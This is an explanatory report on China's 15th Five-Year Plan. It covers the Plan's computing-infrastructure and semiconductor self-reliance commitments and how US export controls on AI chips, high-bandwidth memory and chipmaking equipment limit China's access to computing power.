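# Computing infrastructure and semiconductor self-reliance in China's 15th Five-Year Plan

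## What a five-year plan does, and the terms needed to read this one

China's five-year plans set out what its leadership wants the economy, government and society to achieve over five years. The first began in 1953, on the Soviet model. The fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030, and its full title is the Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development (the Plan). It is about 80,000 Chinese characters long, and its subjects range from grain output to nursery places. It includes a programme to build computing infrastructure for artificial intelligence and to make more of the necessary chips in China, at a time when the United States restricts which chips and chipmaking machines Chinese companies can buy.

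The early plans fixed quotas for goods such as steel, cattle and grain. *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan* (Hofman, 2026) dates the break with that model to the 1990s, after China had declared itself a "socialist market economy". It describes the current plan as a strategic guide that the Communist Party leadership uses to coordinate the separate decisions of many officials and companies. The national planning commission, originally a copy of the Soviet agency Gosplan, became the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) in 2003 (Harris, *Plenums and Plans in China*, 2026). It still leads the drafting.

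### From Party recommendations to ministry plans

The process starts inside the Party, whose Central Committee adopted recommendations for the Plan on 23 October 2025. Xinhua published them five days later as *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025). The NDRC and other ministries then expanded them into a more detailed draft. The State Council, China's cabinet, submitted that draft to the legislature, the National People's Congress, on 5 March 2026, according to Lexis China's *China Unveils 20 Major Targets in the Draft Outline* (2026). The Congress approved the Plan on 12 March by 2,758 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions, according to Wei (2026), and CGTN (2026) reported its publication on 13 March. The Congress has never voted down an item on the agenda of its annual session, as Jamie Horsley notes in *What to look out for at this year's meeting of China's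 legislature*, the collection of essays opened by Czin and Pearson (2026).

On the same day, the Congress passed a law on how such plans are made. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) describes the law as codifying existing practice, so the law is also a convenient guide to what a plan is. Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026) prints the final text beside its earlier drafts. Under Article 4, a plan explains the state's strategic intentions, sets priorities for the government's work and guides the conduct of everyone else.

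A plan sets priorities for spending but is not a budget, which the Congress votes on separately every year, as it did on 12 March. The planning law directs central government money first towards a plan's major tasks and projects, but leaves the handling of that money to budget law. A project named in the Plan gets priority for funds, land and permits, but no guaranteed sum. Unlike an ordinary law, a plan has no rules that a court could enforce against a company. The planning law provides for action against officials who abuse their powers or neglect their duties in planning work, but names no penalty for missing a target.

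What gives the Plan its force is the mass of other plans beneath it. Ministries must bring their sector plans into line with it on goals, layout and major projects. Provinces must send their own drafts to the NDRC for alignment before filing the approved versions there, and the government's annual plans break the main indicators into yearly targets. Much of this lower layer appeared in the late summer of 2026:

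- In August Shanghai published an industrial plan that covers chip design software and high-performance computing chips, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils five-year plan for new industrialization and modern industrial system* (2026).
- In early September the industry ministry's plan for information and communications followed, as reported in Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026).
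- On 15 September two government bodies issued the five-year plan for electronic information manufacturing (the electronics sector plan), which carries the Plan into the industry that makes chips and computers.

Officials have personal reasons to carry out the Plan. The law makes progress on it an "important reference" in judging how regions and departments do their jobs, and Hofman calls meeting the indicators key to promotion. This pressure can produce poor results. Schaefer wrote in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that local governments had raced in recent years to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often with little regard for grid capacity or demand for computing power.

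Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the Plan is working. The State Council has to evaluate it at the midpoint and again at the end, but each evaluation needs the Party leadership's consent before it goes to the legislature. Before the law passed, Changhao Wei, who follows the Congress for the site NPC Observer, warned in the essays introduced by Czin and Pearson that such review could remove candid analysis. The draft law simply required the government to publish the midterm evaluation, but the final version requires it to do so "in an appropriate manner", which gives it considerable discretion over what to disclose on a subject as sensitive as chips.

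### Expected and binding indicators

The Plan opens with a table of 20 headline indicators, each labelled expected or binding. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translates the "expected" label as "anticipatory" in the table and "indicative" in a later chapter, but the Chinese original, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), uses the same word, *yuqixing*, in both places.

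A binding indicator is a target the government is obliged to meet. The authorities divide it up and assign each part to a department or region, which then answers for it. An expected indicator is an outcome the government wants and tries to bring about indirectly, through policy, institutions and law. A state economist quoted in People's Daily's *20项主要指标，描绘未来五年中国发展新图景* (2026) says expected indicators leave the leading role to the market. Of the plan's 20 main indicators, 12 are expected and eight are binding. The 13th plan, a decade earlier, had 33 indicators by Hofman's count, almost 60 percent of them binding.

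| Indicator | 2025 | Goal for 2026–2030 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of research and development spending | 9.1% | above 7% a year | Expected |
| Core digital industries as a share of GDP | 10.5% (2024) | 12.5% by 2030 | Expected |
| High-value invention patents per 10,000 people | 16 | above 22 by 2030 | Expected |
| Non-fossil share of energy consumption | 21.7% | 25% by 2030 | Binding |
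| Energy production capacity, in tonnes of coal equivalent | 5.13 billion | 5.8 billion by 2030 | Binding |
| Grain production capacity, in tonnes | 695 million | about 725 million by 2030 | Binding |

None of the 20 indicators measures chips or computing power, so no ministry or province has a headline number for chips that it must deliver by 2030. The closest indicators are the first three rows above, which are all expected, and the Plan's closing chapter takes the same indirect approach to industrial development in general. The chapters on technology are much more forceful than the table, so the lack of a chip target doesn't mean the state will leave chips to the market.

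### A request from a factory

Most of the technical terms in the Plan describe stages in handling a request to an AI assistant. Suppose a press stops at a car-parts factory near Shanghai, and a maintenance engineer pastes the error log into an AI assistant and asks for the likely cause.

Software first splits the text into **tokens**, which are often only parts of words. In this example, the question and the log come to 2,000 tokens and the answer to 500. The assistant runs on a language model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine which token is likely to come next. A developer set these parameters earlier by **training** the model, which means repeatedly passing an enormous quantity of text through it and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Using the finished parameters to answer the engineer, without changing them, is called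 **inference**.

Both consist of huge amounts of arithmetic. **Computing power**, or compute, is the capacity to do that arithmetic, measured in operations per second. As a rule of thumb, inference takes two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters, modest by current standards, therefore needs about 350 trillion operations for the engineer's 2,500 tokens.

An **AI chip** is a processor built to do vast numbers of these multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's H200, an American design, performs roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second when each number takes up eight binary digits, or bits. It could do the arithmetic for the engineer's request in under a fifth of a second. Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese alternative.

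The answer will take longer than that because the chip also has to read from memory. The model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read all the parameters again, which is 70 gigabytes at one byte (eight bits) per parameter. The H200 reads its memory at about 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can write just under 70 tokens a second for a single user, and the 500-token answer takes about seven seconds. The arithmetic circuits are idle for most of that time. Operators reduce the idle time by processing many users' requests in the same pass, but the chip still depends on **high-bandwidth memory (HBM)**, stacks of memory placed right beside the processor to supply data quickly. Self-reliance therefore requires making HBM as well as fast processors.

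Training takes far more computation. It requires roughly six operations per parameter per token, and developers may train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Training also usually needs more precise 16-bit numbers, which the H200 processes at half speed. One chip would take about 200 years to train such a model. Ten thousand chips could finish in a week if none had to wait for another, but in practice they might take two or three weeks. A **cluster** is a group of chips linked closely enough to share a task in this way. The links matter almost as much as the chips because the delays occur there. Inference also needs a cluster when a model is too large for one chip's memory.

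The engineer's request could go to a data centre in Shanghai or to one in Guizhou or Inner Mongolia, where electricity is cheaper. The extra distance adds a few hundredths of a second, which does not matter to someone reading an answer but could be too much for a system controlling a robot arm. Since 2022, a programme called **East Data, West Computing** has steered the construction of data centres towards designated hubs, many of them in western regions. The **national computing network** in the Plan is meant to link data centres across the country, monitor their capacity and send work wherever there is room.

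### Making the chip

Several industries contribute to an AI chip. Engineers design the processor's circuits with specialised software. In fabrication, a factory called a fab builds those circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon. Memory makers separately produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips and wiring them together vertically. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring between them. A shortage at any one step limits the number of finished AI chips.

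A **process node** is a generation of chip fabrication technology, labelled with a figure such as 7 or 5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The figure once matched a physical dimension on the chip. It is now closer to a product name, but a lower number still means more transistors in the same area and less electricity per operation. Mature nodes, usually defined as 28 nanometres and above, are good enough for most chips in a car or a washing machine, but leading AI chips need advanced nodes.

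A fab's capabilities depend heavily on **lithography**, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. A machine projects the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A fab without an EUV machine can still print fine features by splitting one layer's pattern over several DUV exposures. But each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, so costs rise and more chips come out faulty.

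### AI Plus and the export controls

**AI Plus** is the policy of using AI across science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The computing power is meant to support this policy, and the factory's assistant is the kind of application it is intended to promote. The government issued guidance on AI Plus in 2025, and the Plan has a chapter on it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in the same forum as Schaefer, counted 52 mentions of AI in the Plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

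**US export controls** are rules that require companies to get a licence, which the government may refuse, before selling certain goods and technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers them. Since 2022 they have covered advanced AI chips bound for China and much of the equipment for making such chips. BIS decides which chips the rules cover mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The H200 scores about 16,000, based on either 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 1,000 trillion at 16 bits. Kyle Chan, another contributor to the essays introduced by Czin and Pearson, argues that the restrictions have left Chinese policymakers "hyperfocused" on self-sufficiency. Besides chips, his list of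 weak points includes design software and the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. The Plan's term for the remedy is *zizhu kekong*, "self-reliant and controllable", meaning technology that no foreign government or supplier can cut off.

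## What the Plan says about digital infrastructure, computing power and chips

The Plan covers AI hardware in several chapters. Chips appear in the chapters on industry and science. Data centres appear in the chapter on infrastructure and in another on computing power, algorithms and data, while a section on international cooperation has a line about offshore computing. Numbered boxes beneath the chapters list individual projects. The verbs are the best guide to how firm each promise is. A promise to "build" (*jianshe*) a stated quantity can be checked in 2030. "Study" (*lunzheng*) means only a feasibility study, and "explore" (*tansuo*) is weaker still. The table sorts the main commitments in the National People's Congress text by their wording.

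| Wording | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Expected indicator | Research spending up more than 7% a year; core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 |
| "Build", with a number | 500,000 5G-Advanced base stations; 1 million 50G fibre ports |
| "Build", "develop" or "accelerate", with no number | The national computing network and its monitoring platform; data centre clusters at national hubs; AI chips; advanced chip manufacturing; low-orbit satellite internet |
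| "Study" | Very large AI clusters |
| "Explore" | Offshore computing facilities; prizes as a way of funding research |

The two indicators set fairly modest targets. Research spending, which statisticians will measure at constant prices, is already growing faster than the 7% floor, so growth could slow and still meet it. Core digital industries rose from 7.8% of GDP in 2020 to 10.5% in 2024, already above the 14th Plan's goal of 10% for 2025. After gaining 2.7 percentage points in four years, they need another two in six years to reach the new target of 12.5%. The category also includes telecoms, software and internet platforms, so it could reach that target without any progress in advanced chips.

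### Communications, satellites and data

The Plan gives quantities only for digital infrastructure that China already builds well, namely 5G-Advanced and 50G ports. 5G-Advanced upgrades existing 5G with faster links. The 50G ports are for fibre networks in which one optical line from the operator's exchange splits to serve many homes or offices, which share up to 50 gigabits a second. The communications sector plan of early September repeats both numbers and adds its own targets, including several for data centres.

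| Measure | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, in exaFLOPS | 1,590 | 9,800 |
| Advanced data storage, in exabytes | 540 | 1,700 |
| 50G fibre ports | 20,000 | 1 million |
| 5G base stations per 10,000 people | 34 | 50 |
| Share of the population using 5G | 85.7% | 95% |
| Power use of new large data centres, as a multiple of what the computers need | 1.25 | below 1.2 |
| Infrastructure investment over five years, in yuan | 3.7 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

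Adding 16 base stations per 10,000 people in a population of 1.4 billion would mean about 2.2 million new ones, of which less than a quarter would be 5G-Advanced. Operators are to offer peak download speeds of 10 gigabits a second at busy places such as stations and industrial parks, and peak upload speeds of 1 gigabit a second in main urban districts. The Plan says commercial 6G will begin "at an appropriate time" but gives no year.

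Unlike the Plan, the sector plan also includes a network for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The network would give each agent a registered identity, a way to prove that identity and an address where other agents can find it. It is partly a means of control, since the government also wants to monitor agents for as long as they operate.

The Plan commits the government to deploy low-orbit satellite internet constellations faster but gives no number of satellites. The sector plan specifies global broadband coverage, more than 100 gigabits a second per satellite, links between satellites and some processing on board.

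Officials are to compile one national ledger of data resources and build collections of text for training AI, along with high-quality datasets for energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health and finance. The Plan also includes bases for labelling and exchanging data and a high-speed network to carry it. The Plan sets no quantities for any of these, and the rules on what data developers may lawfully use for training are still to be written.

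### Computing power

Chapter 7 opens with the rule that all infrastructure, from railways to data centres, should be built *shidu chaoqian, bu guodu chaoqian*, or "moderately ahead of need, not excessively ahead". Building early makes sense for works that take years to finish and last for decades. But AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones arrive, so a half-empty data centre is a worse investment than a half-empty railway. The second half of the phrase is meant to prevent overbuilding of the kind Schaefer described, in which local governments raced to build data centres. Chapter 16 repeats it as a warning about government investment in general.

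Under Chapter 12, the state will "accelerate" the development of data centre clusters at the national hubs, while other regions may expand only "moderately", if they have suitable conditions, and only for uses that cannot tolerate delay. It also promises nationwide monitoring and dispatch of computing power, cheaper access for small companies, and data centres planned together with renewable electricity. The chapter uses the phrase "self-reliant and controllable" to describe the computing hardware and software that China should develop to run together.

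The most cautious wording is for very large computing clusters. EUCLERA translates the Chinese, *lunzheng jianshe chaodaguimo zhisuan jiqun*, as a promise that "feasibility studies will be conducted" on building them. The Plan uses the same two verbs for a research station on the Moon. This is well short of an order to build, but under chapter 62 a project still at the preparatory stage can begin construction before 2030 once conditions are ripe. The Plan doesn't define "very large".

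By September the ministries had gone further. The communications sector plan provides for the "orderly deployment" of clusters of 10,000 chips and of 100,000 or more, and the electronics sector plan supports clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The clusters still to be studied are presumably even larger, or would be sponsored by the central government.

The communications sector plan also gives the total that the Plan leaves out. AI computing power is to grow from 1,590 to 9,800 exaFLOPS, where one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. That is a sixfold increase, or about 44% a year. The sector plan's table does not give the bit length of the calculations. The increase equals the computing power of about 8 million H200s if the calculations are 16-bit, or about 4 million if they are 8-bit. The table also does not label its targets as expected or binding.

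The sixfold rise in computing power in that table is hard to reconcile with investment in information infrastructure by telecom operators and larger internet companies, which barely changes, at 3.8 trillion yuan over five years compared with 3.7 trillion in the previous five. The planners may expect the price of computing to fall steeply, or money to move from base stations to AI servers. Companies outside the count may also pay for a good part of the new capacity. Probably all three play a role, but the target looks harder to meet if domestic chips stay scarce and expensive.

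Chapter 14 briefly mentions "offshore computing facilities" as something to explore, along with infrastructure for moving data across borders, but this wording doesn't commit the government to act. The phrase could mean data centres in other countries, or it could mean sites inside China that process foreign customers' data under separate rules, since *li'an*, the word for "offshore", has that sense in Chinese trade and finance policy. The communications sector plan suggests the first meaning, as it encourages companies to build and run computing facilities in emerging markets.

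### Chips

Chapter 8, on core technologies, has the strongest language of these passages. In EUCLERA's translation, the state will "adopt unconventional measures to drive decisive breakthroughs" in six fields: integrated circuits, which are listed first, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The Chinese for "unconventional", *chaochanggui*, is closer to "outside the normal rules", and many English accounts prefer "extraordinary". Chapter 11 uses the same word to describe how universities are to set up courses in AI and integrated circuits, although EUCLERA translates it differently there.

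The Plan doesn't define these measures. The sentences that follow give some idea of them:

- The government will publish technical problems and let any qualified team bid to solve them, a method called "open competition".
- It will also set several teams to work on one problem in parallel and see which does best.
- Special arrangements will move skilled people onto major tasks.
- Funders will try out prizes and subsidies paid after a project has delivered.

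China was already using most of these methods before 2026, so what is new is mainly the permission to bend ordinary procedure. The drafters kept the phrase almost word for word from the Party's recommendations of October 2025, so an official who wants to approve a risky chip project quickly can cite the Party leadership as well as the legislature.

The same sentence also uses the phrase "full-chain", which means working on every step of production at once. The entry on integrated circuits in Box 3, on new industries, shows what this covers. It lists mature nodes first, which companies are to refine, and then advanced nodes, where they are to improve their manufacturing capability. It then lists equipment, materials, components, high-performance processors and high-density memory.

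The entry also includes two other groups of technology. The first consists of wide-bandgap semiconductors, including newer versions made from gallium oxide or diamond, which handle high voltages and heat. They matter for electric cars and power supplies but do little for the speed of an AI processor. The second group is more relevant to AI. Chips that calculate inside their own memory would avoid much of the wait for data that slows a language model as it generates text. Three-dimensional integration stacks circuits on top of one another, and optical links carry data between them as light. Each offers some extra performance to a manufacturer that cannot print the finest circuits, though the Plan does not present them as substitutes for a better process node.

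The Plan covers AI chips separately, in Box 8 on frontier science. The box's first entry commits the state to developing "high-performance AI chips" and a dependable set of basic software to run on them. The other entries cover quantum computers, nuclear fusion, gene editing and the Moon. Pairing the chips with software is sensible because developers will not switch to a processor that cannot run their existing programs.

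None of these passages gives a target process node, production volume or market share for Chinese chips. The Plan does set numerical targets elsewhere. Its energy box lists 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 100 gigawatts of offshore wind, and its agriculture box includes a self-sufficiency rate, with Chinese breeders to supply 85% of the core seed stock. There are good reasons to treat chips differently. Progress depends partly on what Washington and its allies allow Chinese companies to buy, so any target could prove unrealistic within a year. An earlier industrial policy, Made in China 2025, set a goal of 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials, and foreign governments quoted it against China for years. But without a target, any judgment in 2030 about whether the "decisive breakthroughs" happened will depend on how "decisive" is defined.

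### What changed from the 14th Plan

The 14th Plan of March 2021 also had no chip self-sufficiency target, and its floor for research spending was the same 7%. It listed integrated circuits among seven fields of frontier research, covering design software, equipment, materials, advanced processes, memory and power semiconductors. The 15th Plan moves integrated circuits to the box on new industries, where they are listed first, but leaves AI chips in the research box. The promise of extraordinary measures is also new. The 2021 text included a "battle" for core technologies and a whole-of-nation system to fight it, but nothing in it allowed officials to go outside the normal rules.

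The Plan's treatment of computing has changed more since 2021. The 2021 text, published 20 months before ChatGPT was released, focused on big data and supercomputers. It called for a handful of national hubs for data centres, and machines capable of one and then ten exaFLOPS. It already included some of the current programme, such as the central dispatch of computing power. The 2026 text adds data centres built specifically for AI, a market in leased computing, and a chapter whose title lists computing power before algorithms and data.

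Chorzempa gave counts of 52 AI mentions in the 2026 plan and six in the 2021 plan, but published counts for the 2021 plan differ, so the ratio is only a very rough guide to the change in emphasis. The location of the mentions is more informative. About 40 of those in the 2026 Chinese text are in Part Four, on digital policy, and most of these concern the use or regulation of AI in schools, clinics, factories and government offices. Integrated circuits come up by name in only three places in the chapters on industry, science and education.

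Numbers like these support the view that policy has moved from self-sufficiency to deployment. The consultancy China Policy takes a version of this view in *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities* (2026), a note on an industry conference in Wuhan in April. It places the ministry's priorities within a wider shift in emerging industries, from basic research and core capabilities towards profitable applications. At the conference, the ministry's vice minister, Xiong Jijun, included faster deployment among the priorities for the next five years.

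This is a fair description of AI policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the Plan's text on chips. The wording on chips is stronger than in 2021, and chapter 8 also promises a marked rise in basic research as a share of all research spending. Import substitution was also still government policy just before the Plan. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) translated the government's previous short-term plan for electronics as *2025-2026 Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry*, and the translation's introduction describes a call for "more vigorous import substitution" in semiconductors.

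The two aims are also more closely connected than the reading implies. Chapter 8 joins them with the phrase *yi yong cu gong*, which means using a technology to improve it. A new chip has faults that only customers find, and its software matures only when programmers have a reason to write for it. Using more AI in factories and hospitals creates those customers, provided the data centres serving them run on Chinese chips. The communications sector plan also calls for more effort to adapt computing facilities to domestic chips.

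The aims still conflict. A hospital that wants the best AI service this year may be better off with a data centre that uses Nvidia processors, if it can get them. The Plan has no rule for that case, so the choice depends on procurement policy and whoever runs the data centre.

### The electronics sector plan

The electronics sector plan, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wrote with the NDRC, has 17 tasks and nine special projects. According to China Daily's *Blueprint significant for e-info sector* (2026), the tasks fall into four groups: industrial foundations, the competitiveness of finished products, new sources of growth, and governance. "Full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" is the first task in the first group.

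The content follows box 3 closely, down to the gallium oxide and diamond, but adds items that are not in the Plan. Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) lists electronic design automation, the software engineers use to lay out a chip, and core intellectual property, the ready-made circuit designs that companies license for their own products. Another addition is analog chips, which handle signals such as sound, temperature and voltage and are essential to cars and power supplies. The ministries also want a stock of mature, reliable "shelf products", so that a manufacturer looking for a Chinese part can buy one that already works. Zhang Xiaorong, an analyst at the Cutting-Edge Technology Research Institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the tasks explicitly include "solving choke points", meaning the places where a foreign government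 could halt production.

The targets are for the industry's larger companies to increase their combined revenue from 17.4 trillion yuan in 2025 to more than 30 trillion (about $4.5 trillion) by 2030, and to spend 3.5% of revenue on research. The revenue target requires growth of about 11.5% a year. Revenue grew 18.5% in the first half of 2026, and if it grows at that rate for the whole year, growth of about 10% a year will be enough after that.

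Zhang argues that the revenue target has no foundation without controllable chips. That may be right over the long run, since an industry that depends on imported parts can lose access to them. But the target does not measure dependence, because a factory that assembles phones around a foreign processor adds the full price of each phone to the total. China's sales of integrated circuits were 1.73 trillion yuan in 2025, equal to about a tenth of the industry's revenue, so even a very good five years for chipmakers would add less to the total than strong sales of phones, computers and batteries.

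The ministries back computing clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, as well as less conventional work on in-memory, quantum and space-based computing. They also aim to build an "advanced computing ecosystem" and strengthen the hardware that AI runs on. Ao Li, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, told China Daily that AI was rapidly expanding demand for accelerators, high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging, optical connections and liquid cooling.

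The fourth group of tasks extends the Plan's concern about overbuilding to manufacturing. *Plan strengthens foundations of the digital sector* (China Daily, 2026), a set of interview excerpts with Ao and a colleague, Liang Linjun, discusses competition so fierce that it wipes out profits. The ministries' response is to coordinate production capacity across the industry, revise its regulations and set up early warnings for when too many companies expand at once. This will take some judgement for chips, because spare capacity in mature nodes drives prices down and hurts the companies the Plan is meant to strengthen, but China also has reasons to keep more factories than the market needs in case it loses its foreign suppliers.

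## How US export controls limit China's access to computing power

US export controls on AI hardware restrict finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and software, and foreign factories' work for Chinese chip designers. Since November 2026, they have also restricted the use of American chips in data centres outside China. Few of the rules are outright bans, so their effect depends largely on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications. BIS nearly always refuses applications under a "presumption of denial" and weighs each one on its merits under "case-by-case" review.

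The controls also apply to goods made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from Taiwan or South Korea can fall under US law if its manufacturer used American software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. A separate blacklist, the Entity List, requires licences for sales to named companies, which have included Huawei since 2019.

### Finished AI chips

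The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips by performance in October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip passed a threshold for arithmetic speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast at arithmetic as its best chips but had slower links. *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that BIS put too much weight on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale, and underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips.

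BIS dropped the link-speed test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. Since then the main test has been total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step counts as two operations. The speeds in Nvidia's data sheets already include both operations, so they only need to be multiplied by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The rule ignores the doubled speed that data sheets often also list for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some zeros.

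At 16 bits, the three chips score as follows:

- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824

The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could split a powerful processor into several small ones that each stayed under the TPP limit. A data-centre chip is in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. A second, somewhat less restricted category starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

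| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 | Strictest category |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Below both categories |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Strictest category |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, below the rule's threshold of 2,400, and its performance density is just under the threshold of 3.2.

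TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, however. The H20 has 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth. Running the 70-billion-parameter model from the factory example, the H20 could generate up to 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with just under 70 on an H200. Training depends more on arithmetic, so it would take nearly seven times as long on the H20.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 would also need a licence, because of its memory and link speeds. It did not publish a new threshold. That summer it agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

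### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS implemented the decision through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January. The rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and remains under the presumption of denial.

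An exporter has to meet several conditions to get the more lenient review:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States before export.
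- The buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

The exporter must also list remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. Taken literally, this requirement would produce a very long list for a Chinese cloud company, since most of its customers are in China.

The testing condition also lets the US government collect a 25% tariff on the chips. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that the rule coincided with higher US tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so sending them to an American laboratory for testing makes them US imports before they go to China.

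Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing record on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). As of 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications (Huamani and Rugaber, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026), about a quarter of the number requested. The 50% cap would have made it hard to approve them all, because exporting 3.4 million chips would require US sales of at least 6.8 million of the same models.

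EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names some of the buyers. ByteDance and Tencent, each counted with a subsidiary, had approval for 150,000 chips. Alibaba, DiDi and Kuaishou had approval for 75,000 each, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as companies with ties to the Chinese military. The committee also alleges that Nvidia proposed using possible smuggling fronts for some of the sales. Nvidia says its shipments were legal and authorised.

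If all the approved chips were H200s, they would add about 870 exaFLOPS at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits. The 16-bit figure is just over half of China's official 2025 total, and the 8-bit figure is slightly more than all of it. The bit length of the official total is unstated, so it is unclear which comparison applies.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. EconoTimes reports that BIS's May tables label the transactions "Approved, not shipped". Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia later, in its third quarter, sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China despite holding approvals,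 and it has left further licensed sales there out of its forecasts.

Opinions differ on whether these sales serve American interests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues against them because they give China more high-end chips, and so a better chance of building advanced models, and create enforcement problems. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued that American companies competing abroad would help hold back their Chinese rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions.

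### High-bandwidth memory

BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product in December 2024. A memory stack needs a licence if its bandwidth is more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold that all HBM then in production exceeded. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean companies that make most of the world's supply. Under an exception, companies can export some slower HBM without a licence for packaging under supervised conditions, but not the fast kinds that leading AI chips use.

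HBM still reaches China inside finished chips. BIS does not treat HBM as a separate item once a manufacturer has packaged it with a processor, so the licence for an H200 also covers the six HBM stacks inside it. A Chinese company that buys an H200 can use this memory but cannot easily move it to a processor of its own. Chinese buyers also reportedly stockpiled HBM in the months before the rule, and they can still put it into domestic chips.

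### Chipmaking equipment and design software

The October 2022 rules also covered equipment for factories that make advanced chips in China. For processors, this means the 16 or 14 nanometre generation and below. Memory chips have separate limits. The rules also bar Americans from helping to develop or produce such chips in China without a licence, which affects the engineers who install and repair machines as well as the companies that sell them.

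US rules alone could not cut off supply, because some of the most important chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. Both governments introduced their own controls in 2023. The Dutch government has never let ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, ship one to China. It also requires licences to export ASML's immersion DUV machines, which print chip patterns through a layer of water and are the best alternative to EUV for making advanced chips.

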